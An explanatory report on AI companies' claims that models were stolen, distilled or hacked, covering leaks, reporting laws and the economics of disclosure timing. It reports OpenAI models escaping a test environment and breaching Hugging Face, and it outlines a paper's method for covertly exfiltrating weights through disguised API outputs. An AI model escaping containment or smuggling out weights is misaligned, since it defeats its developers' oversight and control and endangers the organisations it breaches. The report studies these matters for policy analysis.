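# Claims by AI companies that their models were stolen or hacked, and what the timing of disclosure shows

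## What do AI companies mean when they say a model was stolen or hacked?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, sometimes announce that a rival has copied a model, that an intruder has entered their systems, or that a customer has used a model to attack someone else. Governments make similar announcements. In this report, an "incident claim" is any such public statement by a company or government. Outsiders can seldom inspect the evidence, and the announcements often come close to a policy debate, product launch or funding round. Readers usually dispute three separate questions at once: whether the incident happened, whether the company described it accurately, and whether the company timed the announcement to its own advantage.

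Some of the confusion arises because "stolen" and "hacked" can refer to events with very different consequences: a copied file, a contractor's borrowed login, or several million ordinary-looking questions sent to a paid service.

### What there is to steal

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model predicts text well, and the developer then adjusts them further so that it gives useful answers. A 2024 report on protecting weights by the research organisation RAND calls them the "learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Toner (2026), who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the file for a leading model is several terabytes and costs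 tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model, alter it and build on it without paying that cost.

Most customers use a model through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The weights stay on those servers, and the developer can monitor the traffic and close accounts.

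Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Google researchers developed an early form in 2015 for image and speech recognition. With language models, it now mostly means prompting a strong model to write training material for a different one. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models this way, and academics routinely distil commercial models. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese firms of distilling its Claude models through fraudulent accounts, describes the technique as widely used and legitimate. The companies that have complained object to distillation without permission. They say their terms of service forbid this use by competitors, which makes it a breach of contract. Toner leaves open whether it could also count as taking a trade secret by improper means.

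She is more certain that nobody can steal a whole model by distillation. Someone who steals the weights has the model itself, while a distiller has only a large number of its answers and still needs a model of their own to train, chips to train it on and people who know how. The answers let them shorten or skip some phases of the work.

### The kinds of incident

Copying a model's weights, which security researchers call exfiltration, is the most serious kind of theft. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) worked out what it might involve for a model like GPT-4. They assume that the attacker is already inside the server and sends the file out over the network, hidden in ordinary-looking answers to fake customer accounts. The number of days this takes, T, is the compressed size of the file divided by the product of the data each account receives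 per day, the number of accounts, and the share of that data that can hide something. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing on any given day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T. If p were 1 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a theft lasting 100 days would succeed about 37 per cent of the time, and one lasting six days about 94 per cent. Compressing the file therefore makes the theft more likely to succeed, because it takes fewer days. The researchers shrank a small open model sixteenfold with little loss of ability, and they argue that methods like theirs could cut a theft from months to days. All of this is calculation and laboratory work, not a record of an actual theft from a company.

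In mass querying to train a rival model, a firm buys answers through the developer's API, often under false names. The firm doesn't break in, but the developer objects to what it does with the answers. Toner classifies this as misuse of a service, alongside scams and other forbidden uses. US developers accused Chinese companies of it in early 2026, and three US agencies alleged the same against six China-based firms that September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

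A serious intrusion into a company's systems may not touch its models. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an attacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and taken information about how the company develops its technology. Such know-how is harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while a technique sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can escape in a conversation, perhaps in a single sentence. Such a technique may also be valuable. The paper notes that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months.

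Intruders can also target a supplier. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which sells training data to leading US developers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies, reports that in the same month an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could in principle shut the group out again, which no developer can do to someone who has the weights.

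An employee can steal material without hacking in the usual sense, because they already have a password. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding of taking large volumes of confidential material while he worked at Google in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the company's AI chips. Accidental or careless leaks differ from both hacking and employee theft, because the person who releases the material may intend no harm or may not know it has been released.

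The last kind of incident is misuse of a working model. An attacker signs up for the service, or takes over somebody's account, and uses the model to write malicious code or run a scam. Nothing is taken from the developer. The victim is a third party, and the developer is closer to a witness, though it owns the tool. A headline that mentions AI, hackers and a company's name could describe this or an intrusion into the company itself, so it helps to find out which before reading on.

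### When weights did get out

Two early cases are well documented, and neither looks much like a break-in. Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave them to approved researchers, case by case. By early March, a member of the message board 4chan had posted a file-sharing link to the weights. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model, and Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, noted that anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and deploy it. Meta did not report a break-in. Its spokesperson did not deny the leak, and said that some people had tried to get round the approval process. A takedown request sent to the code-hosting site GitHub in Meta's name was better evidence that the weights were real, because it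 described one user's copy as an unauthorised distribution of Meta's property, and a company has little reason to claim copyright over a file that is not its own.

In January 2024 someone with the handle "Miqu Dev" posted a very capable model without explanation on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that users suspected it came from the French company Mistral. Some suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company was known for releasing models with little announcement. Within days its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. He did not demand its removal but suggested that the poster might credit Mistral, and he told the public to "stay tuned" for newer work. His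 confirmation of the leak also promoted Mistral, but that is no obvious reason to doubt it.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft since then of the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Toner's April list of known thefts covered know-how, chip designs and training data but no weights, although she ranks weights as the asset most in need of protection. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a 4 December Financial Times report on security reviews of the two companies. According to that account, both stood at or just below level 3 of 5 on RAND's scale for protecting weights, enough to stop criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers. The reviewers warned about what could follow a theft but did not report one. The lack of a confirmed case is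 limited reassurance, since a competent state thief would not advertise a theft and the developer might never notice it.

Some claims come from outside the companies. In November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, presented 7.7 terabytes of files in *numbat* as an unfinished Anthropic model. The user's evidence is a codename that, by the user's own account, had been public since a leak of Anthropic source code in March, an architecture that "matches what would be expected", and the internal consistency of the files. A forger could produce all three, and consistent files don't establish who trained the model, or whether anyone did. Without confirmation from Anthropic or tests of how the model behaves, this is an unverified allegation by an anonymous user.

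### The parts of a claim

An incident claim usually combines several assertions, and some can be true while others are false. The basic ones are that an incident occurred, how large it was, and who was judged responsible (attribution). Many claims also describe the part AI played, and nearly all include some statement about harm.

It is easiest to check whether an incident happened when the material is public. Anyone could download the Mistral model and try it, for example. In cases of mass querying, the logs belong to the developer, so outsiders start with the developer's account.

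Measuring the scale of an incident often involves judgement. Anthropic estimated that the querying it complained of came to more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. It also wrote that the resellers involved mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder. Someone therefore had to decide which exchanges to count, and Toner describes the total as interactions that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts".

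To attribute activity, investigators may tie it to an account, the account to a person, the person to an employer, and the employer to a government, with less certainty at each step. For example, an engineer who queries a rival's model from an office network is not necessarily acting on orders. In the Mistral case, some people correctly guessed where the model came from but were wrong about who had released it.

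AI's role matters most in claims of misuse. A company can accurately say that hackers used its model whether they had it translate an email, explain an error message, or carry out most of an intrusion with little supervision.

Informed people who accept that an incident happened tend to disagree about how much harm it did. Anthropic wrote that the accused firms' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil US models, but she told the senators that public information does not show how much this helps them, and she doubts that it is the main reason they keep up. More evidence that the querying took place would not settle this disagreement without evidence of what the student models gained.

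### Six dates and one lag

Every incident also has a sequence of dates. Typically, the incident starts, the company detects it, and the company contains it by closing accounts or shutting the intruder out. Investigators then identify who was responsible, the company privately notifies customers, partners or officials, and somebody makes the incident public. The order can vary, and some steps may never happen. For example, a journalist may publish before the company has told anyone, or the culprit may remain unknown.

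The disclosure lag is the time from a stated starting point to publication, so its length depends heavily on which starting point is used. If a hypothetical developer publishes an account on 30 June of an intrusion that began on 3 March, the lag is 119 days counted from the start of the intrusion, but shorter if counted from a later date, such as when the developer discovered it.

| Starting point | Invented date | Days until publication |
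|---|---|---|
| Start of the intrusion | 3 March | 119 |
| Detection | 14 April | 77 |
| Containment | 21 April | 70 |
| Attribution | 2 June | 28 |
| Private notice | 9 June | 21 |

A disclosure lag is almost meaningless without its starting point. The developer can truthfully say that it went public four weeks after establishing who was responsible, while a critic can truthfully say that it kept quiet for eleven weeks after learning of the intrusion. The full 119 days overstate how long the developer kept quiet, because it did not know of the intrusion for the first 42, but they matter to a customer whose data was exposed throughout.

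Real announcements often omit the dates needed for this calculation. Anthropic's post on distillation is dated 23 February 2026, but it gives no date for when any of the three campaigns began or when the company noticed it. Companies can also disclose an incident and its source on different dates. According to Lawfare, Hugging Face disclosed a breach of its own systems on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July.

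### False, exaggerated or well timed

A fabricated claim describes an incident that did not occur, or one that the company knows had some other cause. An exaggerated claim describes a real incident but overstates part of it, most easily the scale, the role of AI or the harm. The exaggeration may be unintentional, and it may come from someone other than the company. For example, Faisal's account of the December security reviews places the two developers "at or just below" level 3, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both below it. A company can also understate an incident, and has reasons to if it wants to keep its customers. After OpenAI's July announcement, Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, raised both possibilities.

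Strategic timing, a separate matter, means choosing when to disclose for the effect on an audience. The disclosure itself may be entirely true. Suppose the hypothetical developer was ready to publish in mid-June but waited because legislators were to debate AI security on 1 July. The delay would not make the intrusion less real or the description less accurate. Server logs could confirm the intrusion but not the reason for the delay. An outsider would need the developer's internal messages, or an account from someone involved in the decision, to establish that reason. Without such evidence, the three weeks between private notice and publication could just as well have been meant to give customers time to repair their systems.

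## What must a company report, to whom and how soon?

The hypothetical developer could delay its announcement until a legislative debate because probably no law required it to announce anything. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule that an AI company must tell the public when someone steals, copies or breaks into a model. Legislators have written several narrower duties to address particular concerns, such as mass casualties or misled investors. A company whose incident raises none of those concerns can usually keep quiet, or choose what to publish and when.

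### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

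Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or copying of them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Loss of control of a model must also cause death or bodily injury to count. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts too. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

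A thief who copies the weights of a leading model and quietly runs them has therefore not caused a reportable incident. The 15 days would begin only when the developer discovered that the theft had hurt somebody, which might be many months later or never. The part of the act that protects whistleblowers has a wider definition, which includes weight theft that leads to damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but it does not add to what the company must report.

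The report can be brief. The state's form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to identify who was responsible or supply evidence. Members of the public can also file reports through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

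The legislature exempted these reports from public records requests, but officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary may have to be vague to keep companies anonymous, because so few train frontier models.

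A large developer (annual revenue above $500 million) that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. The same maximum applies if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. This somewhat limits what a company can announce, but a complaint that a rival copied its models' answers would rarely be a statement about catastrophic risk.

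In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment breached Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho's outlet that the governor had been wrong to veto his broader earlier bill.

California could still act by other means. Its attorney general opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports his allegation that poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". A subpoena can produce far more detail than an incident report, but officials must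 first learn of the incident some other way.

Two days after the lawsuit, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended wider incident reporting and a state power to order a dangerous model shut down. Neither recommendation is law. The week before, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, had similarly said that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

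New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators would rewrite much of it to match California's law, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A New York developer must also report when it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, while California requires a report only once one definitely has, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). New York's rule makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by prolonging its investigation.

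An office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the state's attorney general can enforce parts of it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares that law with the other two.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets deadlines in days for these models. Signing the code is voluntary, and is a way for developers to show that they comply with the act.

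According to the law firm BCLP, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The count starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

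The code is much stricter than California's law on stolen weights. Its drafters gave the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and a breach can be reportable even if nobody has died. Companies report to the AI Office, not to the public. How strict the code is in practice will depend on how companies read it. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says the code leaves open questions about the criteria for reporting serious incidents, and expects this to give developers some leeway.

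### Listed companies and critical infrastructure

Only one of these duties, disclosure to investors, normally leads to a public document. Companies with securities registered in the United States use Form 8-K to disclose important events between their regular reports. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has required most of them to disclose any cybersecurity incident that is "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule applies to Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but not to privately held developers.

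The company has four business days to file, counted from the day it decides the incident is material, not the day it discovers the intruder. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expects companies to make that decision "without unreasonable delay", a standard that is open to dispute. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the filing must cover the nature and scope of the incident, any stolen or altered data, the likely effect on the business and the steps taken to repair the damage. If the company doesn't know some of this yet, it files an amendment later.

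A company can ask for more time if publication would endanger national security or public safety. It has to send the Department of Justice a concise account of the facts behind its concern, and the attorney general must decide within the same four business days, under the department's guidelines (Department of Justice, 2023). The attorney general can delay the filing by up to 30 days, as the National Law Review explains, and can extend the delay. If the attorney general refuses or fails to answer in time, the company must still file on the original date, according to SEC staff. At least where this rule applies, a company that says the government asked it to stay silent is therefore making a claim about a formal procedure.

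The United States also has a law for critical infrastructure, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Covered organisations will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These deadlines will not bind anyone until CISA finishes the detailed rule, which will also settle which companies are covered. CISA published a draft in 2024, and Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported in July that the agency hoped to finish within two months. On 4 September, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) still discussed what the final version might contain.

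| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | No; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Incident, or reasonable belief in one | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The company has no duty to publish it |
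| EU code of practice | Serious incident that the model caused or may have caused | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | No |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Material cybersecurity incident | Company's decision that it is material | 4 business days, unless the attorney general allows a delay | SEC and investors | Yes |
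| CIRCIA (not final in September 2026) | Substantial incident or ransom payment | Reasonable belief in the incident; payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | CISA | No |

### Three incidents under the same rules

Suppose a developer suffers three incidents in which nobody is hurt: a thief copies its weights, a rival uses false accounts to collect millions of answers for distillation, and an intruder reads its internal messages.

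| Rule | Stolen weights | Mass distillation | Internal messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not reportable without death or injury | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| New York | Probably the same as California | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| EU code | Reportable within 5 days | Probably not reportable | Open to argument |
| Form 8-K | Public filing, if the company is listed and the theft is material | Doubtful | Public filing, if the company is listed and the theft is material |
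| CIRCIA | No duty until the rule is final | No duty until the rule is final | No duty until the rule is final |

The entries for New York assume that its definition of an incident follows California's, as the 2026 amendments were meant to ensure.

Reporting dates can differ widely even for stolen weights, where two of the rules may apply. In the previous section's invented timetable, set in 2026, the developer detects an intrusion on 14 April and works out who was responsible on 2 June. If it has signed the EU code and knows on the first day that its weights are gone, it must tell the AI Office by 19 April. If it is also a listed company and decides on 2 June that the theft is material, its public filing is due on 8 June, 55 days after detection. The SEC might well object that seven weeks was too long to take over that decision. If the attorney general granted a 30-day delay, the filing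 would be due on 8 July. The developer would have no deadline in California.

Mass distillation is the hardest of the three to fit into these rules. The rival never gets access to the weights, so California's clause on weights doesn't apply. A listed company could argue that the false accounts were a cybersecurity incident, because the SEC's definition covers unauthorised activity through a company's systems that endangers the information on them. But the rival received the same kind of answers as any paying customer, so the company would have to explain why investors should see this as a security breach rather than a breach of contract. Anthropic published its complaint about distillation in February 2026 and was apparently free to choose the date.

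The California definition mentions only weights, not the know-how in internal messages, however valuable it may be. The EU code would apply only if the company judged the intrusion to be a serious breach connected with a model. Laws on personal data could require a notice if the messages contained enough information about customers or staff, but not if the thief took only research ideas. A private developer could suffer all three incidents without having to tell the public about any of them.

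### What companies publish by choice

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents therefore comes from announcements that no law required. Companies can make these announcements in several ways, which differ in how easily the audience can check the claim.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports, which collect cases of people misusing their models. Each company chooses which cases to include and can hold one for a later report. A blog post usually covers a single incident and can appear within hours. In both formats, the company decides how much technical detail to include. The most useful details for outsiders are indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses or file hashes, that other organisations can use to look for the same intruder in their own systems.

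A letter to legislators or officials has a narrower audience and often includes a request. It may contain evidence that the company would not publish. This can help the recipients, but everyone else has to rely on their summary. Companies sometimes approach officials after an incident without making a new claim about it. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The company may have learned something from the breach, seen an advantage in the change, or both.

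Companies also brief selected reporters, often on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time. Unlike a blog post, a briefing gives a good reporter the chance to question the company and ask the accused for a reply. However, a reporter with a day or two can seldom do much technical checking, so the first round of coverage tends to follow the company's account.

OpenAI's notice about TanStack is an ordinary example of a voluntary disclosure. TanStack is a collection of free software components that many web developers use in their products. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of its packages within six minutes, according to Paubox's *OpenAI TanStack incident exposes rising software supply chain risk*, which draws on TanStack's account. When someone installed one of these versions, the malicious code searched their machine for passwords and other credentials.

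Two days later, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) disclosed that the malware had reached two employees' devices. From there the attackers got into some of the company's internal code repositories and took what OpenAI called "limited credential material". The repositories also held the certificates that computers use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. The company said it had found no evidence of access to user data, damage to its products or theft of its intellectual property, but it replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June.

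The notice includes practical details that a publicity exercise would hardly need. OpenAI listed the last app versions signed with the old certificates, and said it would wait a month before revoking them because immediate revocation could stop people from installing or opening genuine apps. It also made the embarrassing admission that it had begun to introduce settings after an earlier incident that would have blocked the malicious package, but the two devices did not have them yet.

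OpenAI's disclosure leaves some gaps. It said OpenAI had "recently identified" the problem but gave no date, so readers can calculate the two-day lag only from TanStack's account, counting from the start of the attack. The main text mentions certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows, while the questions and answers below it add Android. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm but did not name it, and it published no indicators of compromise, though TanStack had already described the attack. Outsiders can confirm that attackers compromised TanStack, but they have only OpenAI's account of what happened on the two devices.

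OpenAI had good reasons to publish quickly. Mac users had to take action and would have wondered why. The attack on TanStack was already public, and other companies were checking their own machines. A company doesn't face these pressures when only it would notice what an intruder took.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's latest technologies from an online forum where employees discussed them. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

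The public found out on 4 July 2024, about fifteen months after the staff meeting, when The New York Times published the story. The full text is available in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The account relies on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident. A former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had already alluded to the breach on a podcast. In its published replies, OpenAI disagreed with him on other matters but did not deny that the intrusion had happened. The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, as the article discloses. The lawsuit may have affected the article's emphasis, but it gives little reason to doubt the basic facts.

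According to the two sources, the executives did not disclose the incident for two reasons. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, so there was nobody outside the company to warn. The executives also took the hacker for a private person who had "no known ties" to any foreign state, so they saw no danger to national security.

Some employees still worried that if one hacker could get in, China or another foreign adversary could too, and they questioned how seriously the company took security. Aschenbrenner, who managed technical work on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo after the breach. He argued that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

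OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information, but the real motive was political. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, replied that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised and that these "did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. The dispute doesn't settle whether his warning was right, but the intrusion had at least shown that an outsider could reach the company's technical discussions.

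The executives' point about customers is valid, though limited. Data breach laws mainly protect people whose information is stolen, and here the stolen information was OpenAI's own. None of the AI reporting rules described above existed in early 2023. The SEC's requirement had not yet taken effect and would not have applied to a private company. There was also a reasonable argument that the theft had done little harm to anyone else. The Times article reported little evidence that the AI of the day posed a significant national security risk. In the same article, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society.

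OpenAI's judgement about the hacker is harder to accept, because the published account doesn't explain how the company reached it. "No known ties" to a foreign government may mean that investigators looked hard and found none, or that they had no way to look. The FBI could have compared the intrusion with others it had seen, and OpenAI could have asked it to do so without telling the public. Fear of bad publicity might explain why OpenAI published nothing, but it is a weaker explanation for not calling the FBI.

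## What can a company gain or lose by choosing when to disclose?

OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for about fifteen months after telling its staff, and there is no sign that the silence hurt the company in that time. Hacked companies seldom meet the assumptions behind a well-known argument in economics, which implies that companies gain nothing by hiding bad news. The ways those assumptions fail help explain when companies disclose.

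### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the unravelling argument in 1981. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) explains it for sellers who know the quality of their goods. Buyers treat all silent sellers alike, so the best of them gains by disclosing its quality. The sellers who are still silent are then worse on average, which gives the next best a reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst.

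The same reasoning applies to incidents. Suppose five AI developers have each had an incident, with losses of $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million. Investors know about all five incidents but not the size of each loss. If no developer discloses its loss, investors mark each company down by the average, $30 million. The developers that lost $10 million and $20 million do better by publishing the true figure. The average for the other three is then $40 million, so the developer that lost $30 million publishes too, and the one that lost $40 million then does so for the same reason. Investors can now work out that the last developer lost $50 million, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet.

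In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that companies with worse news can be better off staying silent if disclosure itself is costly, for example because it brings lawsuits or helps competitors. Suppose disclosure costs $12 million. The developer that lost $10 million is now down $22 million if it publishes, which is still better than being down $30 million by staying silent. The average for the silent four then rises to $35 million, so the developer that lost $20 million publishes as well, at a total of $32 million. The process stops there because the next developer would be down $42 million by publishing and only $40 million by staying silent.

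The cost of disclosure may also fall with time. In lecture slides on Verrecchia's model, Zhu suggests that this could explain why companies delay reporting their accounts. Similarly, describing a security flaw is dangerous until it is repaired and fairly harmless afterwards.

In 1985, Ronald Dye dropped a different assumption, that outsiders know the company has something to disclose. If the example also includes five developers that had no incident and can't prove it, and all ten say nothing, the average loss is only $15 million. Only the developer that lost $10 million gains by publishing, which raises the average for the other nine to about $15.6 million. The developer that lost $50 million is therefore marked down by less than a third of its actual loss. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), Jung and Kwon developed Dye's idea that some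 bad news stays hidden because investors can't tell whether managers know nothing or are hiding something.

| Invented case | Losses disclosed | Loss investors assume for a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| All five had incidents; disclosure is free | $10m, $20m, $30m, $40m | $50m |
| All five had incidents; disclosure costs $12m | $10m, $20m | $40m |
| All five had incidents; disclosure costs $16m | $10m | $35m |
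| Five more developers had none; disclosure is free | $10m | $15.6m |
| Two more developers had none; disclosure is free | $10m, $20m | $24m |

Jin and colleagues found that silence can benefit the sender even without these complications. In their laboratory game, a sender saw a number and chose whether to show it truthfully or stay silent, and a partner then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and partners earned more when it was accurate. People played 45 rounds, switching roles and partners, but senders still disclosed less than the theory predicts, and partners still guessed too high when they saw nothing. Guesses improved when the researchers told partners how often senders had disclosed each number. Investors and officials may be more suspicious than people in a laboratory, but they have less chance to practise.

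These models fit admissions much better than accusations. As Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, they assume that whatever a firm discloses is true, perhaps because an auditor has checked it. In the example, the news is also bad for the company that publishes it. A developer that accuses a rival of copying its model is making a claim that is rather flattering to itself and hard for outsiders to check. It has little reason to hide such news and some reason to exaggerate it.

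### Why announcements come in clusters

One company's announcement can make investors more suspicious of the others. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models a firm that may have private news while related public news is expected. The firm can't take back a disclosure, so it has a reason to wait. If the public news is good, its share price may rise higher than its own report would have taken it. Bad public news makes investors think worse of every silent firm, and some firms then do better by disclosing immediately.

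In this model, therefore, only bad news clusters. Acharya notes in a summary that real earnings warnings show the same asymmetry. Firms may also stop disclosing before an expected public announcement. The economists were surprised that the clustering appears only if firms can publish before the outside news arrives.

In the invented example, suppose a well-known company reveals that hackers entered through a tool that many developers use. Investors who had assumed that five of the silent developers were untouched now assume that only two were. This change makes disclosure the better choice for the developer that lost $20 million, which was better off staying silent a week ago, even if the two companies never spoke to each other.

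Disclosures can also cluster for more ordinary reasons. Companies that share a supplier may discover the same attack on the same day, as could easily have happened with TanStack, and a reporter who has written about one victim will call its competitors. Coordination would also produce similar dates, but establishing it takes other evidence, such as messages between the companies. The model is less useful for explaining the accusations that US developers made against Chinese firms in early 2026, because the accusers were not admitting anything. Even so, a company may find it easier to accuse a foreign rival after another company has done so.

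### What researchers found in data breaches

Most evidence on disclosure timing concerns stolen customer data at publicly traded US companies, for which researchers have share prices and hundreds of cases with known dates. Few of these companies resemble a privately held AI developer.

Amir, Levi and Livne's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018) tested the prediction that firms admit to mild attacks and hide severe ones. They examined 276 incidents between 2010 and 2015. In 143, the company disclosed the attack by the time outsiders discovered it. In 47, it had known for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider found out. The companies treated the other 86 as immaterial. Share values fell by 0.72 per cent on average in the month after a company disclosed an attack promptly, and by 3.56 per cent in the month after outsiders exposed a hidden one.

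From these figures the researchers estimated how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack. In Dye's model, a firm on the borderline loses the same amount whether it discloses or not. Its loss from disclosing therefore equals the chance that a silent firm is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average loss from hidden attacks. The researchers took 3.56 per cent as the average hidden loss and assumed that disclosed losses were spread evenly between zero and the borderline, which puts the borderline at twice the disclosed average, or 1.44 per cent. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives about 40 per cent, so on this estimate managers disclose when investors already see a 40 per cent chance of an attack.

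The 40 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumed spread of losses, and it cannot include attacks that never came to light. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself, although the researchers report that their result holds after correcting for this. On a separate ten-point index of severity, hidden attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32, which supports the result only weakly.

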